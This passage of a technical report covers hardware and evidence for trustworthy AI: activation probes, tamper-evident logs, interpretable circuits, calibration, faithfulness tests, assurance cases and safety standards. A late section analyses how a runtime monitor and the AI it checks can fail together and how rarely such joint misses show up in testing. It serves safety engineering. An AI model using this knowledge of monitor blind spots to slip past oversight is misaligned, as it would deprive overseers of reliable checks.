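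The camera unit hardly needs fast explanations, because the driver couldn't read one in the 50 milliseconds before the brake command, and an investigator can calculate one afterwards from the stored images. The hospital needs an explanation within seconds, because the doctor has to see the relevant passages before she prescribes. If the patient's record has 20 passages and each run of the model takes 0.2 seconds, rerunning it with each passage deleted in turn takes about 4 seconds, while a Shapley estimate from 1,024 combinations takes almost three and a half minutes.

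### Recording a network's internal values

Attribution scores show which parts of an input mattered but not how the network used them. An investigator needs the network's internal values, called activations, to see that. A large language model might have 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 two-byte values per token. That is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes a second at 1,000 tokens a second.

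An accelerator's memory moves data far faster than that, so the hard part is getting the values out and storing them. If data left an accelerator in confidential mode at the 3.5 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for incoming data, recording would use more than a third of the connection's bandwidth. The hospital would also have to store 54 terabytes of activations a day if it handled 10,000 daily requests of 4,096 tokens each.

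The chip can therefore record selectively:

| What the chip keeps | Bytes per token | Per 4,096-token request |
|---|---|---|
| Values from all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 5.4 gigabytes |
| Values from every tenth layer | 131,000 | 537 megabytes |
| Scores from 100 probes | 200 | 819 kilobytes |
| The text and a TOPLOC fingerprint | 12 | 49 kilobytes |

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is dealing with a child's dose. In its simplest form, it multiplies each of a layer's 8,192 values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A hundred such probes need about 1.6 million operations per token, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion, so the accelerator could run them with almost no loss of speed. The accelerator could also save the full activations whenever a probe's score was unusually high.

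The last row of the table relies on exact reruns. The hospital can store the text and the random seed, recalculate any activation later and use the TOPLOC fingerprint to help confirm that the rerun matched the original. This takes about a hundred-thousandth of the space of a full recording, and it lets the investigator use methods developed after the model gave its answer. But the supplier of a closed model would have to allow such reruns inside a confidential virtual machine.

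An investigator who distrusts the hosting company also needs proof that nobody has edited the record. The accelerator could hash each entry with the previous entry's hash and sign the latest hash, so that changing or deleting an entry would break the chain. It would have to do this before the data reached the host computer, which the company controls. This goes well beyond the logging that the EU requires. The record would also need encryption, because activations can reveal the contents of a patient's notes. A hospital might want to keep probe scores inside the protected area for the same reason. NVIDIA takes a similar precaution by disabling performance counters in confidential mode.

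OpenAI already monitors its models with detectors that use their activations. Researchers also train a second network to rewrite activations as a long list of *features*, most of them zero at any moment, which are often easier to interpret than the original values. But a probe can find a property in the activations that did not affect the model's answer. To establish that it did, researchers need to rerun the model with that value changed, so the hardware must let them alter internal values as well as read them.

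### Circuits made of readable rules

A *Tsetlin machine* learns rules instead of weights that multiply its inputs. Each rule, called a *clause*, is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "this pixel is light and that one is dark". When they do, the clause adds votes for or against each possible answer. Suppose one clause gives 5 votes to "7" and −3 to "1", and another gives 2 votes to "7" and 4 to "1". If both clauses hold, "7" wins by 7 votes to 1. Like a logic-gate network, the machine consists mostly of simple logic, which makes it cheap to build as a circuit.

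Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator*, made a chip with 128 clauses. It slides a 10-by-10-pixel window across each image, and a clause votes if its pattern appears in at least one of the 361 positions. They compared it with chips running other networks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits:

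| Chip | Accuracy | Energy per image (nanojoules) | Images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine, digital | 97.42% | 8.6 | 60,300 |
| Convolutional network, analogue | 97.9% | 3.32 | 3,508 |
| Spiking network, mixed | 95.35% | 12.92 | 40,000 |
| Convolutional network with three-valued weights, mixed | 97.1% | 180 | 549 |

The Tsetlin chip does well on MNIST, but that is an easy test. Tunheim and colleagues estimate that a larger version would reach 79 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Comparable chips with binary networks reach 86 per cent, and one analogue chip reaches 95.8 per cent with a small transformer. The larger version would use an estimated 0.9 microjoules per image, compared with 3.8 for one of the binary chips. The camera unit could easily spare the extra energy, so this saving would not make up for the loss of accuracy it needs.

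A Tsetlin machine's model can contain too many conditions for a driver or crash investigator to make sense of, although Tunheim and colleagues call its output "highly interpretable". An average clause in the chip's model includes about 12 per cent of the 272 possible conditions, so the model contains roughly 4,200 conditions about light and dark pixels and their positions. The version for photographs would have four sets of 1,000 clauses with 16 conditions each, or 64,000 conditions in all. An engineer could pick out the few clauses with the most votes in a particular decision, but the other clauses might have changed the result.

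Clauses are useful as explanations because they are the calculation itself, so the full list can't misrepresent how the machine reached its answer. They are also easier to read when the inputs mean something on their own. A rule with three conditions about weight, age and kidney function would make more sense to a doctor than a rule about 33 pixels. But the designer has to make the chip output the clauses. For each image, Tunheim and colleagues' chip sends the main processor the predicted category, not the clauses that voted for it. Reporting each of the 128 clauses as a single bit would add 16 bytes per image.

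*Decision trees* are more familiar, and *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) notes that they still outperform deep networks on tables of data. An ordinary processor works down a tree one question at a time. *Analog content addressable memories with memristors* (2019) describes a memory that checks every path at once, because each row stores one complete path from the first question to an answer. An invented tree for a drug dose shows how this works:

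| Row | Kidney function | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30 | Any | Ask a pharmacist |
| 2 | 30 or above | Below 50 kg | Half dose |
| 3 | 30 or above | 50 kg or above | Standard dose |

A patient with a kidney function of 45 and a weight of 70 kilograms matches only row 3. The memory finds this row in one cycle, and the row provides both the answer and the explanation. *Tree-based machine learning performed in-memory with memristive analog CAM* (2021) extended the method to *random forests*, which combine the answers of many trees. *Efficient and Variation-Tolerant Tree Inference via Compact and Scalable Mapping* (2026) cites a speed-up of more than 120 times over an NVIDIA V100 GPU for such hardware.

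Large forests are much less readable, since a doctor would have to read one matching row from each of perhaps several hundred trees. The limits stored in analogue memory can also drift. If the 30 in the table drifted to 31, a patient with a kidney function of 30.5 would get the answer from row 1, although row 3 is the match under the printed rules. The explanation would then be wrong even though the model was readable.

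*Neuro-symbolic* systems use a neural network to recognise things and explicit rules to reason about them, much as DARPA's CLARA programme intends. *REASON* (2026) presents an accelerator for the reasoning, which runs poorly on GPUs because its memory accesses are irregular. On six workloads, the accelerator was 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and embedded GPUs and 310 to 681 times as energy-efficient. It completed tasks in 0.8 seconds on 2.12 watts, which would suit the hospital but is 16 times too slow for the camera unit. The rules also explain only the reasoning. If the neural network misses a pedestrian and classifies the road as empty, the vehicle can still hit the pedestrian even though the system can show every step from "empty road" to "do not brake".

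*Architecture for a hardware based explainable neural network*, a patent from the company UMNAI, describes a design that aims to make the whole network readable. The design divides the possible inputs into regions and fits a simple formula in each. An engineer can write the result as rules such as "if the distance is below 40 metres, then score = 0.2 + 0.03 × speed". The circuit calculates the answer and its explanation in one pass, so it needs none of the repeated runs described above. UMNAI also claims that the design loses no accuracy or speed. UMNAI didn't have to prove this against rival designs to get a patent, so buyers should ask for results on their own tasks. The formulas would be much harder to read if their inputs were millions of pixels instead of a speed and a distance.

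### Circuits that report uncertainty

A doctor also needs to know how sure the system is, which is close to NIST's principle of knowledge limits. The network's own confidence score is unreliable because it can be high for an input unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to run the network several times with small random changes to its weights and measure how much the answers vary. A chip can generate the random numbers itself, and some experimental designs use the natural noise of their memory cells instead. If each run takes 2 milliseconds, 20 runs take 40 of the camera unit's 50 milliseconds.

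The reported confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. A test laboratory can check this by grouping the answers. In this invented example of 1,000 frames, the unit is too confident:

| Reported confidence | Frames | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
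| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | None |

The average gap, weighted by the number of frames, is 6 percentage points. Accuracy figures don't show this gap, so a specification should set a separate limit for it. The laboratory should also repeat the test in fog and at extreme temperatures, since heat can change the noise in analogue memory. A Tsetlin machine's winning margin could be a rough measure of confidence, but the designer would still have to check how often the machine was right at each margin.

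### Explaining the hardware itself

Speith, Speith and colleagues argue in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2024) that explaining the software is not enough, because a system can't work properly if its chips don't. They define a chip as explainable to a particular person in a particular context if someone can give that person information that enables them to understand it. They say chips are hard to understand because few people have the expertise, design tools can produce a different circuit each time they run, and companies keep their designs secret.

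The researchers asked 18 hardware experts to rate five existing approaches: trusted factories, standards and certificates, open designs, testing and verification, and physical inspection. Standards and certificates scored highest for how well they would work for end users, with only 2.6 out of 5. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and the experts were guessing what other people need. It does fit the hospital's position, though, since an open root of trust helps a specialist look for mistakes but a doctor would learn nothing from the circuit diagrams.

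Speith and colleagues suggest labels for chips, modelled on nutrition labels. A label for the hospital's accelerator might state whether its memory is encrypted, who can sign its firmware, how long it will receive updates and which attacks it is not designed to withstand. The hospital's security team could use that information to choose a hosting company, even if the doctors never read it.

### How to test an explanation

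The most direct test is to remove the features that an explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, set out the procedure for heatmaps of skin lesions:

1. Divide the image into 196 square patches and rank them by their average score in the heatmap.
2. Replace the patches with blurred versions in 20 stages, starting with the highest-ranked.
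3. Record the network's score for its original answer after each stage. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly.
4. Start again from a fully blurred image and restore the patches in the same order. The score should now rise quickly.

The area under each curve summarizes the result, but it means little without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a network that identifies plant diseases, ran the test on 200 images. When it restored the patches, its two heatmap methods scored 0.932 and 0.925 (higher is better), and a random order scored 0.902. The leaf fills most of each picture, so almost any patch contains some evidence. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the better heatmap method clearly beat a random order both when removing pixels and when restoring them.

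Blurring creates images unlike any the network was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the network on blurred images would avoid this, but *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that the test would then examine a different network. The paper found no consensus on the best way to measure faithfulness, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still calls the verification of heatmaps an open question. The 2026 paper also proposes choosing the ranking that gives the best possible curves. If a supplier did this, a good result on the same curves would be weaker evidence, so the buyer should add a test that the supplier hadn't optimised for.

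One such test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, which should change the heatmap completely. If the heatmap still outlines the pedestrian, the method is just detecting edges in the image and reveals nothing about the network. The plant-disease and sign-language studies both ran this test and found that their heatmaps depended on the trained weights.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested stability by shifting each image slightly, adding noise and comparing the heatmaps. They caution that a useless heatmap can score well on stability because it hardly ever changes, so the stability test has to be used together with the removal test.

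Among the studies of faster or more efficient explanations, only the one by Dehghani and colleagues relied mainly on removal tests, and it simulated a small chip's limits instead of using a real chip. Bhat and Raychowdhury checked that the scores added up. Pan and Mishra relied on examples, as did Siddique and colleagues, who also used the near-zero correlations. A carmaker should therefore run the removal and random-weight tests itself, on the finished chip at its actual precision, because approximate arithmetic can change which features an explanation highlights.

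A faithful explanation can still lead people to worse decisions. Dehghani and colleagues warn that explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they left a planned review by medical experts for later. The hospital could test this by giving doctors 200 suggested doses, 20 of them wrong, with and without explanations. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
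|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses accepted (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Correct doses rejected (of 180) | 18 | 5 |
| Total mistakes | 24 | 15 |

The explanations reduced the total number of mistakes, but the doctors accepted four more wrong doses, and accepting a wrong dose is far more dangerous than making an unnecessary second check. The hospital should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. It would also need many more than 20 wrong doses in the test, because a difference of four could easily be chance.

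## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A test result or certificate supports a claim about a system only if there are good reasons to think it applies to that system. An *assurance case* sets out those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. Whoever approves the camera unit or the hospital's model can use it to find the weakest step in the supplier's reasoning.

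### Building an assurance case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the usual parts of a case, including *defeaters*, which are doubts that could overturn a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. A case for the camera unit's 50-millisecond limit might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Claim.** The brake command leaves the unit within 50 milliseconds of the image reaching the chip.
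- **Setting.** The chip is between −40 and 105 °C, and all the unit's other functions are running.
- **Argument.** The chip does three things in turn, so the total can't exceed the sum of their slowest times. Preparing the image takes up to 3 milliseconds, running the network 42 and sending the command 2, which makes 47.
- **Evidence.** The compiler's schedule allots 42 million clock cycles to the network, and a test laboratory has measured the other two steps.
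- **Defeater.** The network takes 42 milliseconds only if the chip runs at a billion cycles a second. If the chip slows by 10 per cent to avoid overheating, the network takes 46.7 milliseconds and the total is at least 51.7.

The carmaker could resolve this doubt by showing that the chip keeps its full speed at 105 °C. If the chip slows down, the carmaker could improve the cooling or use a smaller network. It could also limit the case to temperatures up to 95 °C, but then the case would not cover the hottest days.

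Engineers tend to look for evidence that their design works. Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), counters this with a search for defeaters, including whole cases for the opposite conclusion. A carmaker could pay a separate team to argue that the unit will miss its deadline. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible source of doubt and notes that engineers add claims and evidence to a case as they deal with its defeaters.

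*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that confidence in a conclusion depends on the reasoning and on every premise. If a case needs five premises and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25 per cent.

Assessors may accept some of the remaining doubts as *residual*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to a claim that monitoring would detect all novel cyberattacks within a day. One doubt was whether detection would be fast enough. If assessors accept that doubt as residual, they then set it aside under this method and weigh only the evidence that monitoring can detect attacks. That seems risky when speed is part of the claim. The paper also notes that the method gives no threshold for sufficient evidence, presumably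 because the threshold depends on the use. A buyer should therefore set one before seeing the supplier's results.

### The aviation standards

DO-254, the main standard for aircraft electronics, dates from April 2000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), which adds further objectives. For custom chips, the FAA expects developers to check that the requirements are right and to verify the circuit's timing across variations in temperature, power supply and manufacturing.

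DO-254 treats a GPU as a complicated bought-in part. The FAA classes any off-the-shelf chip with graphics processing as complex, and accepts that verifying every configuration is impractical. Because the chip's maker usually keeps the design data private and did not develop the chip for aircraft, the FAA concentrates on how the buyer uses it. The buyer should deal with the chip's known errors and identify how the functions it uses can fail. For the two most critical levels of hardware, the buyer should also show that unused functions can't disturb the others, and plan for accidental changes to critical settings. These steps would be good practice for the camera unit too, but they provide no evidence that a neural network runs correctly on the chip. The FAA's guidance also doesn't cover bit flips caused by radiation.

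*Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to apply the European version of this guidance, and separate guidance on multi-core processors, to chips that combine processor cores with accelerators. A revision of DO-254 has a target date of March 31, 2028, according to the page for *WG-128*, the group responsible at the European standards body EUROCAE. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) pairs the revision with new FAA guidance.

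SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its publication date has slipped from June 2026 to December 31, 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides, describes a draft that covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The draft excludes information security, human factors and the two most critical levels of aircraft function. Graphics processors and memory are "treated as random hardware", which apparently means engineers should estimate how often they break, as with any other part.

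The most useful part of the draft for a hardware designer covers moving a network from the training computer to the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers must show that the network performs as well on the real system as it did after training, which they can't do by checking the software and the chip separately. Europe's regulator, EASA, also expects a new analysis whenever the hardware or software that runs the network changes.

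The FAA worries that the draft pays more attention to how developers build a network than to how the finished system behaves. It wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a bad network. It has made the most progress so far on a low-risk example, agreeing with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. EASA is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

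### Standards for cars and secure chips

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in ordinary road vehicles, so it applies directly to the camera unit. It calls for an assurance argument specific to each project because, the committee explains, AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed universal requirements. The document extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken circuit, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog.

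ISO PAS 8800 covers random hardware errors in AI components, including faults in the camera unit's accelerator. But none of its main clauses is devoted to accelerators, and a carmaker would still use ISO 26262 for the chip's design. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and the project described in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) joined the committee's work programme on October 7. Work on a companion report with worked examples began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

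Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating product security. A *protection profile* sets requirements for one type of product, a laboratory tests a product against them, and a national body issues the certificate. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) presents new profiles for security chips. Optional modules with stricter assurance cover how a chip proves its identity, loads data securely, restricts memory access and limits its built-in test functions. A root of trust or a guarantee processor needs all four. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) may suit the host computer.

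These profiles do not cover neural-network arithmetic. A certificate for the security block beside an accelerator would give the hospital more reason to trust signed reports, but it would not show whether the accelerator calculates correctly. The hospital should also check which version of the product the laboratory tested and which attacks it considered.

### How far each kind of evidence goes

*Assurance 2.0* recommends measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim. One simple measure is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose chips that always meet the deadline pass a benchmark 99 per cent of the time, while chips that occasionally miss it pass 90 per cent of the time. If an engineer thought there was an even chance that a chip always met the deadline, a pass would raise that to only 52 per cent. A pass on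 a stress test would raise it to 91 per cent if reliable chips still passed 99 per cent of the time but unreliable ones passed only 10 per cent of the time.

By this measure, a vendor's promise is weak evidence because the vendor would probably make it whether or not it was true. Its admissions are more informative, so NVIDIA's statement that its confidential mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks is a good reason for the hospital to look for other protection against them.

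The best kind of evidence depends on the demand being judged. The rankings below, from 1 (strongest) to 6, are rough, and a careful benchmark can be better evidence than a careless proof.

| Evidence | Verifiable | Explainable | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 2: can show that the boot code rejects all unsigned firmware, but not that the factory built that design | 4: can show that printed rules match the circuit, but not that people understand them | 1: can cover every stated input, but only if the model of the chip is right |
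| Independent attack testing | 1: shows whether skilled outsiders could forge a report in the time they had, but not whether others could | 3: can find inputs that produce misleading explanations, but not how common they are | 4: shows whether an intruder can lift a limit, but not how often faults break it |
| Fault injection | 3: shows whether a fault can make the chip skip a check, but covers only the faults tried | 5: shows whether a fault can alter an explanation, but not whether a healthy chip's explanations are accurate | 2: measures how many faults the defences catch, but not how often faults occur |
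| Field record | 4: shows how often honest machines fail the check, but not how many forgeries succeeded | 2: shows how people act on explanations, but not whether the explanations are true | 3: measures failures in real use, but says little about very rare ones |
| Benchmark | 5: measures the slowdown from security features, but not their strength | 1: can test whether the named features mattered, but not whether people decide better | 5: gives typical speed and accuracy, but not the slowest case |
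| Vendor statement | 6: sets out what the vendor promises and excludes | 6: names the explanation method | 6: gives the rated limits and conditions |

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

If a system fails at an average rate of *r* times an hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that

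failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

The strictest category in ISO 26262 requires the rate of dangerous random hardware failures to be below 10⁻⁸ an hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years on one unit or 34 years on a thousand. A single failure during the test would raise the required time to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, almost 60 per cent more.

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would accumulate the required 300 million hours in nine months. But the carmaker would have sold the cars before it had the evidence, and the hours count only if someone notices every failure. The hours must also come from the same version of the system. If the carmaker replaces the network every three months, each version gets about 100 million hours, which can support a limit no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

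Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from those of individual components and use fault injection to estimate how many faults the defences catch. To show that the defences catch at least 99 per cent, a laboratory needs to inject about 300 faults and have all of them caught. This is feasible, but the injected faults must resemble real ones in kind and frequency. The calculation doesn't cover a neural network's mistakes, because they don't come from broken components.

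### When the AI and its monitor fail together

Adding a runtime monitor is a cheaper way to reach a low failure rate, provided that the monitor works when the AI does not. Suppose the AI fails once in 10,000 *demands*, meaning situations that require it to act, and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail once in 10 million demands:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

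Now suppose the monitor misses 5 per cent of the cases in which the AI fails. Both then fail together once in 200,000 demands, 50 times as often as before. For a million cars that each need to brake in an emergency once a year, that means five double failures a year instead of one a decade.

Testing the monitor by itself would hardly reveal the problem. If the AI failed once in 10,000 demands, and the monitor missed one ordinary case in 1,000 but 5 per cent of the AI's failures, the monitor's overall miss rate would rise only from 0.1 to 0.1005 per cent. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor on cases that the AI gets wrong. With 59 of these, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss if the monitor's true miss rate on them were 5 per cent. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 of the AI's failures without a miss, and the carmaker would need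 30 million demands to collect that many.

The two systems can fail together even if they share no parts. In this invented example, heavy rain makes both the camera and the radar less reliable:

| Conditions | Share of demands | AI fails | Monitor misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Other weather | 99% | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 39 million |
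| All weather | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 400,000 |

The AI and the monitor have the same overall failure rates as before, and their failures are independent within each kind of weather. They still fail together 25 times as often as multiplying their overall rates would suggest, almost always in the rain. Engineers should therefore estimate the rates separately for each difficult condition and look for shared causes in development, such as the same training images, the same compiler or the same mistaken requirement.

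### Verdicts on the camera unit and the hospital's model

If both suppliers used the best methods available in 2026, the evidence would support some of the six requirements well and others hardly at all.

| Requirement | Verdict | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera unit, verifiable | Supported against tampering by software; doubtful if someone opens the unit | A laboratory secretly alters the firmware, weights or journey records of 10 units out of 20, and the investigator must identify those 10 |
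| Camera unit, explainable | Not yet supported | Masking the object cancels the brake command in at least 99 of 100 replays in each of daylight, darkness and rain |
| Camera unit, bounded | Supported for a chip with a fixed schedule that keeps its full speed when hot; unsupported for a shared GPU | The laboratory measures the delay at both temperature limits, with the recorder running, and compares it with the schedule |
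| Hospital model, verifiable | Supported against the hosting company's remote administrators; unsupported against people who can open the servers | Independent specialists get physical access to one server and try to make an altered model pass the hospital's checks |
| Hospital model, explainable | Not yet supported | Deleting the cited passages changes the dose in at least 96 of 100 sampled cases, followed by a trial with doctors |
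| Hospital model, bounded | Supported for the list of servers; unsupported for their location | An inspector disconnects the site from outside networks, collects signed replies from all 128 accelerators, then shuts down a server to see where its work goes |

The pass marks for explanations are higher than in the original requirements because a sample can overstate the true rate by chance. If masking works in 95 of 100 replays, the true rate could easily be as low as 90 per cent. The laboratory needs 99 successes in 100 to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. For the hospital's 90 per cent requirement, it needs 96.

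On a shared GPU, measurement alone isn't enough to show that the camera unit will always meet its deadline. At 30 frames a second, a laboratory could process 10 million frames in just under four days. If none were late, it still couldn't rule out a rate of one late frame every 31 hours. A fixed schedule gives a reason to expect that no frame will be late, so the laboratory only has to check that the chip follows it.

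The unit's three requirements don't cover how well the network recognises people, so the carmaker needs a fourth, such as missing fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Showing that the unit meets this requirement would take about 30,000 varied encounters without a miss. Until that is done, the evidence supports selling the unit as an aid to an attentive driver, with a separate radar backup, but not relying on it to drive the car.

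If doctors accept 30 per cent of wrong doses when they see no explanation and 50 per cent when they see one, the hospital's trial would need about 93 wrong doses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Once independent inspectors have sealed the server cabinets, the hospital could reasonably start with summaries that doctors check against the record. It should hold back the dose suggestions until the trial is complete.

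### Warning signs of a weak case

A buyer can spot many weak cases without technical tests, by comparing what the supplier claims with what its evidence covers:

- **A claim about the chip stands in for a claim about the system.** "The accelerator meets the strictest safety category" does not mean that the car brakes in time.
- **The supplier tested something else.** The results may come from an older network, a different number format or a server with a security feature turned off.
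- **The supplier gives an average for a limit.** A mean response time of 10 milliseconds is compatible with occasional delays of 100.
- **"No failures" comes without the number of hours or trials.** A hundred successes can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.
- **The supplier multiplies failure rates without evidence of independence.** Two processors may still depend on one power supply.
- **The supplier reports full test coverage of a neural network.** Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one input can exercise every neuron, so a single test can score 100 per cent.
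- **The supplier chose the pass mark after seeing the results.** The buyer should ask for a new test on fresh data.
- **The case contains no defeaters.** The supplier probably didn't look for any, so the buyer should ask what result would have made it withdraw the claim.
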